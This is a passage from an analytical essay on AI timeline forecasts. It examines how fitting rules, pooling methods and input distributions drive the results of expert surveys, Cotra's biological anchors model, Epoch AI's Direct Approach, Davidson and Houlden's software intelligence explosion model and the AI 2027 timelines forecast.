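A gamma distribution has two parameters and usually can't match three points. The fitting rule minimised squared errors in the probabilities, and Adamczewski found that it often matched two points well and missed the third badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The squared error is about the same as for fitting 60% to a stated 50%, even though the fitted curve cuts the chance of a later date from one in ten to one in 5,000. Adamczewski recommends log loss, −[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)], where p is the stated probability and q the fitted one. The first error raises log loss above its minimum by about 26 times as much as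 the second.

He also tried other families, including flexible curves that pass through all three points. Neither the family nor the fitting rule made much difference to the pooled forecast. The pooling rule and the wording of the question mattered far more:

| Analysis | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks; gamma curves; average probability | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
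| Occupations; gamma curves; average probability | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined; flexible curves; median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The first two rows use the earlier analysts' method, although their paper gave 2116 as the 50% year for occupations. The last row, Adamczewski's preferred analysis, changes the question, the curves and the pooling rule together, but he also compared the pooling rules separately. The median consistently gave later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones.

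The year 2843 shows why. If 21% of respondents see almost no chance of automation by some date, the average probability can't reach 80% by then, even if everyone else is certain it will happen. The median doesn't reflect this minority once most respondents are confident. Early on, it also doesn't reflect a minority who expect automation soon. For occupations, the forecasts for 2080 and 2100 clustered near 0% and 100%, so no single pooled probability describes them well.

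Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the average here. He chose it partly because taking the median of probabilities or of years gives the same result. The geometric mean of odds was unusable without an arbitrary limit on extreme forecasts, because many fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0% or 100% at a given date. Averaging years also failed, giving a mean of 784,000 years for a 50% chance of automating all occupations, compared with a median of 70. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, shows with simulated data that averages of such heavy-tailed answers may not converge as the number of answers grows.

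Asking about tasks rather than occupations had a large effect on the answers, even though automating all tasks and automating all occupations should happen at about the same time. Asking for years rather than probabilities also had a large effect. For tasks, the median answer from respondents who gave years was a 50% chance within 20 years. Those who gave probabilities put the chance at 30% within 20 years and 50% only within 40. Adamczewski pooled the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight, partly because readers tend to pick one. Of seven papers he found that cited either result, six reported only the earlier dates, for tasks.

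All these dates reflect opinion from late 2023. Forecasts were already changing quickly by then, as the 50% year for tasks had been 2060 in the 2022 survey. A later survey by AI Digest, *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), collected shorter-range forecasts from 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. According to the same article, the typical respondent expected machines to reach the survey's task-based threshold by 2040.

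The Forecasting Research Institute runs a repeated survey of experts, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticised the question's wording and how the institute presented the results. The experts had predicted what share of the panel would say that the rapid scenario best matched reality. An expert could expect 23% of the panel to choose that scenario while giving it a very different probability. Choosing a different curve or pooling rule could not have fixed this mistake. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute then corrected the report.

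### When the fitted shape matters more

Adamczewski doesn't fully understand why the poor gamma fits had so little effect, but suggests that most of the fits were acceptable. Arithmetic supports this, since an error of ten percentage points in 15% of the curves at some date, all in the same direction, would change the average probability by only 1.5 points. By comparison, asking for years instead of probabilities made a difference of about 20 points for tasks at 20 years.

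The results people quoted were also in the middle of the pooled distribution, where respondents' answers constrain the curves. An estimate of the chance of automation within three years would depend much more on the fitted shape, because respondents who gave probabilities for fixed dates gave none for dates before year ten.

Errors are less likely to cancel out in a small panel, and a risk model often depends on the upper tail. Suppose three experts each give a 10% chance that harm exceeds some threshold, but a bad fit reduces all three probabilities to 0.02%. Averaging the fitted curves does not correct the error, so the model understates the chance 500-fold. The fitted shape can also determine the mean, as the previous section showed.

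## Forecasts built on the compute needed for transformative AI

Some forecasts use computing power to estimate when transformative AI will arrive, rather than asking people for dates as surveys do. Transformative AI here means software with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. The analyst puts a distribution on the amount of computation needed to train it, projects how much computation developers can afford in each future year, and calculates the chance that this amount meets the requirement.

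These forecasts measure compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. *Slowdown After 2028*, an analysis of AI hardware, estimates that training GPT-4 in 2022 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that a data centre due in 2026 could train a model with 4 × 10²⁷. The computing power of the largest training systems grew about 3.55-fold (0.55 orders of magnitude) a year over that period.

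According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec used the number of operations per second the brain performs to predict in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Later forecasts use the computation needed to train a system, not just to run it.

### The simplest case

Suppose the largest training run today uses 10^C FLOP, which isn't enough, and the analyst is sure that 10^U would be. The simplest forecast takes three steps:

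1. Give the requirement a log-uniform distribution from 10^C to 10^U. Its exponent is then equally likely to be anywhere between C and U.
2. Assume that affordable compute grows by g orders of magnitude a year. After T years, its exponent is C + gT.
3. The chance that the requirement lies below this level is the distance covered divided by the total distance, which is gT/(U − C).

With illustrative values of C = 27 and g = 0.5, developers cover five orders of magnitude in ten years:

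| Upper limit | Chance within 10 years | Median wait | Certain after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ | 56% | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10⁴¹ | 36% | 14 years | 28 years |

A distribution that is uniform in raw operations gives a very different forecast. With an upper limit of 10³⁶, the chance within ten years is about 10³²/10³⁶, or 0.01%. It reaches 10% only after 16 years, and the remaining 90% falls in the following two years. Few people would defend such a forecast, because it assumes a 90% chance that the requirement is within a factor of ten of the upper limit.

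The lower endpoint of the starting range has no effect here, unlike in the origin-of-life example. If an analyst starts with a log-uniform distribution from 10²⁰ to 10⁴¹ and learns that 10²⁷ is not enough, the remaining distribution is log-uniform from 10²⁷ to 10⁴¹. The forecast therefore depends on the growth rate, the upper limit and the decision to give each order of magnitude equal probability.

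Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given result. If the requirement assumes today's algorithms, g has to include algorithmic progress as well as growth in hardware and spending. Forecasters call the combined quantity effective compute.

### The biological anchors report

The best-known forecast of this type is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated the compute needed for transformative AI with 2020 algorithms in six ways, each starting from a biological quantity (an "anchor").

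Three of the six assume a neural network somewhat more powerful than a human brain, and calculate the training requirement as

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per training example × number of examples

Cotra centred the first factor on 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain. She centred the network's size on 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters (adjustable values) and derived the number of examples from it, based on how data requirements had grown with size in existing models. The second factor, the effective horizon length, is roughly how much experience is needed to tell whether the model did well. It might be a second for predicting the next word and years for learning to run a research project.

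She gave the horizon length three log-uniform ranges, each spanning three orders of magnitude: 1 to 1,000 seconds, 1,000 to a million seconds, and a million to a billion seconds (about 32 years). Her text gives 8.8 hours as the lower end of the longest range, but the stated width and the median of one year both imply a million seconds, or about 12 days.

The other three anchors work differently:

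- **Lifetime.** A brain performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds uses 10²⁴ by age 32. Cotra "somewhat arbitrarily" set the median a thousand times higher, since AI models need far more data than people do.
- **Genome.** This uses the neural network formula with a horizon of 1 to 32 years, but with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10⁸.
- **Evolution.** Nervous systems have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds. If all the animals alive at any time performed 10²⁵ FLOP per second between them, evolution used 10⁴¹.

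For the lifetime and evolution anchors, she multiplied the result by a skewed lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude. The distribution has a long tail towards higher requirements for the lifetime anchor and towards lower requirements for the evolution anchor.

Cotra then gave no probability to requirements below 10²³ FLOP, the size of the largest training run of 2019, and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. She reasoned that companies would already have paid for such a run if it could produce transformative AI. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and 10% of the short-horizon one, and raised the lifetime median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸. Finally, she combined the six distributions using subjective weights, leaving 10% for the possibility that none would be enough.

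The result looks much like the simple log-uniform case. The fourth column below estimates the combined chance that the requirement is below each median, counting the full weight of lower anchors and half the weight of the anchor itself. The last column shows the same 90% spread evenly over the orders of magnitude from 10²⁷ to 10⁴¹.

| Anchor | Median FLOP | Weight | Chance of a lower requirement | Log-uniform equivalent |
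|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2.5% | 6% |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 15% | 26% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 30% | 42% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 50% | 48% |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 73% | 71% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 85% | 90% |

The two columns differ by at most about 12 percentage points. The comparison is rough because the six distributions overlap, but it shows that the elaborate mixture behaves much like a flat distribution across 14 orders of magnitude.

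Averaging the distributions treats the anchors as rival hypotheses. If they were independent measurements of the same quantity, the analyst would multiply the densities instead. For example, two bell curves on the logarithmic scale might be centred on 10³¹ and 10³⁸, each with a standard deviation of 2.5 orders of magnitude. Averaging them with equal weight gives a standard deviation of 4.3, while multiplying them gives a single curve centred on 10³⁴·⁵ with a standard deviation of 1.8. Averaging suits Cotra's anchors better, since a transformative model can't need both short and long horizons.

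The model combined this distribution with projections of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress to estimate when developers could afford the required compute. The estimated probability that they could do so was about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra gave 2050 as her overall median, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040.

### Which inputs drove the result

Cotra named the horizon length as her biggest source of uncertainty. Its range of values spans nine orders of magnitude and accounts for most of the difference between the short-horizon median of 10³¹ FLOP and the long-horizon median of 10³⁸.

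Even a precise theory of how models learn might not narrow it much. In one of her examples, a fraction q of the training examples have a horizon of one second, the same fraction of the remainder have a horizon of ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. The effective horizon is the average, which is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. The required compute differs about 150,000-fold between these cases because a small share of very long examples dominates the average.

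The median forecast is much less sensitive to the choice of anchors. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective published in February 2026, found that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the model's estimates, because the higher and lower anchors roughly cancel out. The choice matters more for the chance of a very early or very late date. For example, the two lowest anchors provide most of the probability that 10³¹ FLOP would be enough.

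The weight on "none of these" affects the probability for every date, because the model assumes that transformative AI won't arrive this century in that case. Cotra thought a weight of 25% would also be defensible. If the other weights shrink in proportion, the chance by 2050 falls from 46% to 38%, and the chance by 2100 from 78% to 65%.

The growth assumptions mattered at least as much. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 89 experts predicted hardware prices, spending on training and algorithmic progress, among other things. Rose Hadshar and the institute entered the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model, keeping her distribution for the requirement:

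| Growth inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 8% | 46% | 78% |
| Superforecasters' | 3% | 20% | 61% |

With the superforecasters' growth inputs, the model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave 3.8%. Part of the gap may come from the definition in the direct question, which required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a year. The superforecasters may also have rejected parts of the model that the new inputs left unchanged, such as its distribution for the compute required or its assumption that enough compute leads to transformative AI.

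Some of the tournament forecasts soon proved too low. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, while Epoch AI estimated that the largest run of 2023 cost $60 million.

### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

In 2023, Epoch AI published a model that estimates the requirement from the performance of language models instead of from biology. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains the reasoning:

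1. A language model predicts text one piece (a token) at a time. Its average error falls as training compute grows, and approaches a floor set by the unpredictability of the text itself. A 2022 study by DeepMind fitted a formula to this relationship, called a scaling law.
2. The gap between the error and the floor determines how easily a judge can tell the model's writing from a person's. As the gap shrinks, an ideal judge needs proportionally more text to be 90% sure.
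3. Human judges need more text than an ideal one. Epoch AI called the ratio the human slowdown factor and put its 10th and 90th percentiles at 6.6 and 433.
4. If a human judge would need more text than a typical scientific paper contains, the model assumes that the AI can do science as well as a human scientist. The compute needed to reach that point is an upper bound on the requirement, because AI might transform science, or society, in an easier way.

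The scaling law magnifies uncertainty in the slowdown factor. In DeepMind's formula, one part of the gap shrinks with the number of parameters raised to the power 0.34, and the other with the amount of data raised to the power 0.28. If developers divide their compute optimally between the two, the whole gap shrinks with compute raised to the power 0.34 × 0.28/(0.34 + 0.28), or 0.154. Increasing the amount of text a judge needs by a factor of ten therefore takes 10^(1/0.154) times as much compute, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. The slowdown factor's range of 1.8 orders of magnitude becomes a range of about 12 orders of magnitude in compute.

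This helps to explain what happened when Convergence Analysis changed the inputs to Epoch AI's interactive model. The middle column below applies the 6.5 figure to each change, taking the slowdown factor as lognormal:

| Inputs | Rise in the median requirement | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's original values | – | 2033 |
| Slowdown factor from 5 to 100 | 2.5 orders of magnitude | 2039 |
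| Ten times as much text needed | 6.5 orders of magnitude | 2057 |
| Slowdown factor from 2 to 5 | 8 orders of magnitude | 2076 |

Convergence Analysis considered none of these values wildly implausible. Changes in the opposite direction made little difference, and the earliest median was 2025. The model excludes requirements below the largest training run completed so far, about 10²⁵ FLOP, so its forecasts can't move much earlier.

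The scaling law was uncertain too. Epoch AI later reconstructed DeepMind's data from a published graph and concluded that the original formula didn't fit the data. Convergence Analysis put the corrected values into a second version of the Direct Approach, a Python notebook. The median compute requirement fell from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP, and the median date moved from 2054 to 2044. With the original scaling law, the notebook's median date was 21 years later than the interactive model's. Convergence Analysis suspected that the two versions used different estimates for the slowdown factor and the amount of text, and generated the distribution for the compute requirement differently.

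Hadshar also tested the Direct Approach with the tournament forecasts. The median moved from 2036 to 2052 with the experts' inputs and to 2065 with the superforecasters'. Spending growth caused most of the change, followed by algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's range for spending growth was 34 to 91% a year, and the superforecasters' was about 6 to 11%.

### Did the width of the range decide the answer?

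Critics can argue that these models mostly restate the ranges their creators chose. If an analyst spreads the compute requirement evenly over 14 orders of magnitude and developers cover half an order of magnitude each year, the chance that transformative AI arrives in a given year is about 3.6%. Any other set of anchors covering the same span would give a similar figure, so basing the anchors on biology seems to add little beyond an impression of rigour.

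Astral Codex Ten describes two early critics. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model amounted to assuming that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the cost of computing, would continue. He also pointed out that such a complicated model could depend on one or two of its inputs, and that many of the inputs were rough guesses. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected a new method of building AI to make the calculation irrelevant. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky responded that most of Yudkowsky's critique concerned assumptions Cotra's report explicitly does not make.

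The main defence of the wide range is that evidence bounds it at both ends. Past training runs have not produced transformative AI, so it probably requires more compute than they used. It should require less than evolution used, because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight and a deliberate search should be more efficient. Cotra pointed out that the largest training run of 2019 used less compute than evolution did in one second, yet produced a system that could play StarCraft. If training were only as efficient as evolution, that system should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons.

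*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) reviews critics' objections to the evolution estimate and offers an alternative estimate based on thermodynamics.

The evidence at the two ends is a good reason to reject a range that spans 30 orders of magnitude, or one that ends at 10²⁸, but it doesn't determine how to distribute probability between the ends. Lowering the upper limit in the simple formula from 10⁴¹ to 10³⁶ raises the ten-year chance from 36% to 56%. Putting most of the weight on the medium-horizon anchor is a similar choice, and Cotra acknowledged that the weights depend on intuitions that differ from person to person. So the critics are right that judgement determines much of the forecast, though the evidence restricts that judgement.

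### How the forecasts have held up

The largest error was in the growth rate of effective compute. Astral Codex Ten reports that it grew about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra assumed 3.6-fold. Most of the difference came from algorithmic progress, which was about threefold a year rather than the 1.3-fold she assumed.

Cotra warned that she had spent the least time on this input. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months, or fell about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that no model can yet do. But matching the 2012 program was an easy task, and later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard ones.

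The largest models of 2020 used about 10²³ FLOP, 11.5 orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon median. Developers would close that gap in about 21 years at a constant growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, and in about 11 years at 10.7-fold. In the simple formula, correcting the rate from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold multiplies the chance of transformative AI within a given period by 1.85, as long as the result stays below 100%. Lowering the upper limit from 10⁴¹ to 10³⁶ FLOP multiplies it by only 1.56.

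More detailed models give similar results. In 2023, Tom Davidson extended the approach to account for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. According to Astral Codex Ten, John Crox entered Epoch AI's updated growth figures into Davidson's model in 2025 and got 2030.

Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised Cotra's model for using single values for the fall in compute prices and for algorithmic progress, which he thought made it overconfident. Distributions for these inputs would have made their influence easier to see but wouldn't necessarily have corrected the forecast. In the simple formula, the chance is proportional to g, so an even spread of growth rates around 0.5 gives the same ten-year chance as 0.5, unless some rates are high enough to reach the upper limit. To correct the forecast, the analyst would have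 had to raise the average growth rate. If the requirement instead has a bell-shaped distribution with little probability near today's level, a spread of growth rates increases the chance of an early date.

A distribution for growth can also be too narrow. Epoch AI simulated 10,000 possible paths for training compute and projected that the largest model of 2025 would use 10²⁵·⁹ FLOP, with a range from 10²⁵·³ to 10²⁶·¹. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, the largest models of 2024 may already have used about 3 × 10²⁶, roughly twice the top of that range.

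Another criticism emerged only in 2026. Cotra estimated how much less efficient AI is than the brain partly by comparing other technologies with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, observed that most of these comparisons had little to do with the algorithms of 2020 and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. The model nevertheless counts algorithmic progress from 2020. If the compute requirement halves every two to three years, moving that starting date by 20 years changes the requirement for any given year by two to three orders of magnitude.

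## A forecast of software-driven acceleration with log-uniform inputs

Once AI can do all the work of AI researchers, better AI could lead to still better AI even without more computing power. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates how much progress this feedback loop would bring. It builds on Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which argued that the loop could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research.

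Their scenario begins when a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies its research labour by 900. From then on, compute stays constant and only software improves. "Software" means every source of progress except compute, including algorithms and training data.

### How the model works

Software doubles when it improves by as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would help. Davidson and Houlden assume that this has recently taken three months. Their model has three main inputs:

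- The initial speed-up, f, is how many times faster software improves just after full automation. It ranges from 2 to 32, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research, r, are the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. They range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The distance to limits is how much more efficient software can become before it can't improve further. It ranges from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, with a median of 11.

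A fourth, less important input, p, reflects how much extra research labour speeds up progress. The simulation then works as follows:

1. The first doubling takes 3/f months.
2. Each later doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before.
3. After each doubling, r falls by a fixed amount, chosen so that it reaches zero at the limit.

If r is 1, the exponent in the second step is zero and every doubling takes the same amount of time. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last and progress accelerates. Because r falls as software improves, any acceleration eventually ends.

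Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute. One year of overall progress therefore equals two years of software progress, or eight doublings, so "three years of progress in one" means 24 doublings in 12 months.

With median inputs and p = 0.3, the first doubling takes 11 days and the second is about 3% shorter. After 15 doublings, r has fallen to 1 and a doubling takes about nine days. Progress then slows. The first year contains about 35 doublings, or 4.4 years of progress. Changing only r gives very different results:

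| Starting value of r | Years of progress in the first year |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 4.4 |
| 3.6 | 10.9 |

The last figure is almost the full 11 years available before the limit.

Davidson and Houlden drew the inputs at random and found a 57% chance of at least three years of progress within one year and an 18% chance of at least ten. They round these to 60% and 20%, call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers. The model holds compute constant, which probably understates progress. It also assumes smooth trends, so it leaves out the possibility of a radically new approach to AI or an early end to progress with the current one.

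### Where the ranges came from

Davidson and Houlden compared four estimates of the initial speed-up in software progress. Five AI researchers gave answers equivalent to a 10-fold speed-up when asked directly, but their estimates of separate sources of speed-up implied 28-fold. A survey on how much researchers would slow down with less compute implied 21-fold, and a simple economic formula gave 15-fold. These estimates informed the range, but Davidson and Houlden used their own judgement to set a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems might already have made the easiest improvements.

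The range for r starts from a measurement in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which found that training efficiency in computer vision doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Five adjustments together lower 1.4 to 1.2. The last column below shows the chance that r exceeds 1 if the analyst stops at a given step and uses a log-uniform range from a third of that step's value to three times that value.

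| Step | r | Main basis | Chance r exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision estimate | 1.4 | Data | 65% |
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 | Small experiments and productivity studies | 97% |
| Improvements after initial training | 4 | Judgement | 100% |
| No growth in compute for experiments | 3 | Judgement | 100% |
| No larger hardware to design algorithms for | 1.7 | Ratio of two measured doubling times | 74% |
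| Returns worsen before full automation | 1.2 | Extrapolation | 58% |

The last adjustment assumes that r falls steadily to zero over the roughly ten orders of magnitude left before software reaches its limits. It therefore falls by 0.17 per order of magnitude, or about 0.5 over the three expected by 2030. In an earlier version of the calculation, Davidson multiplied 0.17 by six to get a reduction of 1.02, then lowered it to about 0.5 by judgement. Using 1.02 would have put the median at 0.68 and the chance of acceleration at 32%.

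This adjustment also makes r depend on the distance to limits. The same reasoning would give a median r of 0.85 if the limits were six orders of magnitude away, and 1.4 if they were 16 orders of magnitude away.

The distance to limits has the weakest basis. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸ FLOP, compared with 10²⁴ for a human lifetime of learning. They widen this gap of four orders of magnitude to a range of two to six, then add four to ten more orders of magnitude for improvements beyond human learning. Some of these improvements are estimated with rough calculations. For example, language models learn best with about 20 pieces of data per parameter, while the brain has far more connections than data points, so longer training might make learning 10 to 100,000 times more efficient. Other estimates are guesses gathered from interviews.

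### Recalculating the chance of acceleration

Progress accelerates at first if r exceeds 1. For a log-uniform distribution from 0.4 to 3.6, the chance of this is ln(3.6)/ln(9), or 58%. Other distributions give:

| Distribution of r | Median | Chance r exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | 58% |
| Uniform, 0.4 to 3.6 | 2.0 | 81% |
| Log-uniform, 0.4 to 7.2 | 1.7 | 68% |
| Log-uniform, 0.6 to 2.4 | 1.2 | 63% |
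| Log-uniform, 0.12 to 12 | 1.2 | 54% |
| Lognormal, 5th and 95th percentiles 0.4 and 3.6 | 1.2 | 61% |

Width has little effect here because the median is close to the threshold. If a log-uniform range extends from m/k to mk, its median is m and the chance that r exceeds 1 is

½ + ln(m)/(2 ln k)

as long as 1 lies inside the range. With a median of 1.2, ln(m) is only 0.18. Widening the range from a factor of two either way to a factor of ten moves probability away from the median in both directions, and the chance falls only from 63% to 54%. Even an unlimited range would give 50%. A very narrow range is different: if k is 1.2 or less, acceleration is certain.

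The shape matters mainly because it changes the median. A uniform distribution between the same endpoints has a median of 2.0, well above the threshold. A uniform distribution from 0 to 2.4 has a median of 1.2 and gives 58%, the same as the original. Doubling only the upper endpoint also raises the median, which explains most of its effect.

The width of the range matters a good deal for a more distant threshold. The chance that r exceeds 2 is 13% for the range from 0.6 to 2.4, 27% for the original range and 39% for the range from 0.12 to 12. An analyst who tested only the chance of acceleration would therefore underestimate how much the width affects the chance of the most dramatic outcomes.

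If r stayed at 1, the initial speed-up would have to make software improve at least six times as fast as it does now to fit three years of progress into one. A log-uniform distribution from 2 to 32 gives a 60% chance of that, and a uniform distribution over the same range gives 87%.

### What is log-uniform about the distance to limits

In the summary of their paper, Davidson and Houlden describe all the inputs as log-uniform. For the distance to limits, this could mean that the log-uniform quantity is either the possible gain in efficiency, from 10⁶ to 10¹⁶, or the number of orders of magnitude, from 6 to 16. In the section on parameters, they give the number of orders of magnitude a uniform distribution with a median of 11, so the efficiency gain is log-uniform.

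| Distribution | Median, orders of magnitude | Chance of more than 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform in efficiency (used in the paper) | 11 | 60% |
| Log-uniform in the number of orders of magnitude | 9.8 | 48% |
| Uniform in efficiency | 15.7 | over 99.99% |

Davidson and Houlden treat one order of magnitude as one year of overall progress, so ten years of progress is possible only if the limit is more than ten orders of magnitude away. Making the number of orders of magnitude log-uniform would lower the 18% result to roughly 14%, assuming the result falls in proportion to the chance that the limit is that far away. Misreading "log-uniform" this way is a moderate error. A uniform distribution on the efficiency gain would almost remove the limit as a constraint.

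One reader's tests of the online version of the model were consistent with this. Removing the limit gave about a 60% chance of ten years of progress in one year, close to the chance that r exceeds 1. Setting r to 3.6 also gave about 60%, close to the chance that the limit is far enough away. With both constraints in place but r held constant until software reached the limit, the chance was 33%. The steady fall in r accounts for the rest of the drop to 18%. Davidson and Houlden warn that the assumption of a steady fall could be badly wrong in either direction, so the rule for r matters more to this result than the reading of "log-uniform".

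They also tried a version in which AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation. It gave a 32% chance of ten years of progress in one year. Because this version starts earlier, they also raised the median r to 1.7 and moved the limits three orders of magnitude further away. Davidson later explained that with the inputs unchanged, progress would have been slower than in the main model. Most of the increase therefore came from the new ranges.

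### The dispute over precision

When Davidson shared the paper online, one reader objected that the model was far more detailed than the evidence for its inputs justified. For example, Davidson and Houlden guessed that better learning algorithms could improve on the brain's efficiency by a factor of 3 to 30. The reader asked why the figure couldn't be 300 or three million, since known physical limits hardly constrain it. The reader also worried that people who skimmed the paper would take its formal presentation as evidence for the forecast.

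Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it examines each input from several angles. Writing the assumptions as a simulation makes their consequences clear and lets others substitute their own. Davidson accepted that the true uncertainty about the limits is much wider than the simulated range. Davidson also removed the word "exactly" from a statement that the paper shows exactly how big the explosion would be, and added warnings about guesswork.

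Another reader found an arithmetic error. The upper estimates for improvements beyond human learning added up to 14 orders of magnitude, but the paper gave the sum as 12, which the authors had then cut to 10 by judgement. Davidson corrected the sum but kept the 10, and then tested a value of 16. This raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year by about ten percentage points but hardly changed the chance of three years of progress in one.

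The objection is therefore much stronger against the 18% figure than against the 57% figure. The 57% chance of three years of progress in one year depends mainly on r and the initial speed-up, for which there is at least some evidence. But it is still sensitive to judgements about where to centre their distributions.

### Later estimates of the returns to research

Later work gives reasons to put r lower. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that existing estimates come from a period when compute was growing quickly. Some of the progress attributed to research may have depended on that growth, in which case these estimates of r would be too high for a scenario with constant compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much of the measured progress may come from better data, or from a few innovations that help more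 at larger scales. It also calls some estimates in earlier analyses overly conservative, so not all the corrections would lower r.

Limited compute for experiments could make a larger difference. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds that allowing for this bottleneck cuts the returns about threefold, to below 1. Davidson and Houlden's adjustment was much smaller, from 4 to 3. Replacing it with a threefold cut and keeping their other steps gives a median r of about 0.5 and a 21% chance of acceleration.

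*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) splits the feedback loop into two parts. Efficiency is how much research AI does with a given amount of compute, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do. Progress keeps accelerating only if the returns to both exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and 3.45 for capability, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulated draws.

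The efficiency estimate is again very close to the threshold. Treating it as lognormal gives a 56% chance that it exceeds 1, and the capability condition lowers the overall chance further. Tadepalli calculates that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning all the other inputs combined. An explosion never happened in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it happened in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. These results do not account for a possible shortage of compute for experiments or training.

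In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress is already self-sustaining, before full automation. In their model, this requires each one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each one-point rise has raised productivity by about 9% since the launch of coding agents, but that the effect has been growing. Their estimate describes today's partly automated research, so it can't simply replace r in Davidson and Houlden's model.

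## The AI 2027 timelines model and its lognormal inputs

Davidson and Houlden's calculation begins once AI can do all the work of AI researchers. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a forecast of when AI would automate coding, an earlier stage. The forecast accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario in which this happens in March 2027. Most of its inputs are lognormal distributions based on the forecasters' judgement, but the result also depends heavily on the equation that connects them.

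The milestone in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) is a superhuman coder, an AI that does coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it for each human research engineer, using 5% of its computing budget.

### Two ways to estimate the date

The first method extends a trend found by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times people on software tasks and compares the results with AI performance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model at the start of the forecast, had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning that it succeeded, on average, at 80% of tasks that take people 15 minutes. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every three and a half months since 2024, although the recent figure was based on few data points.

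Lifland and Jurkovic gave these inputs as 80% intervals, whose ends are the 10th and 90th percentiles:

| Input | Stated median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon required (Lifland) | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Time horizon required (Jurkovic) | 1.5 months | 16 hours to 2 years |
| Doubling time | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
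| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

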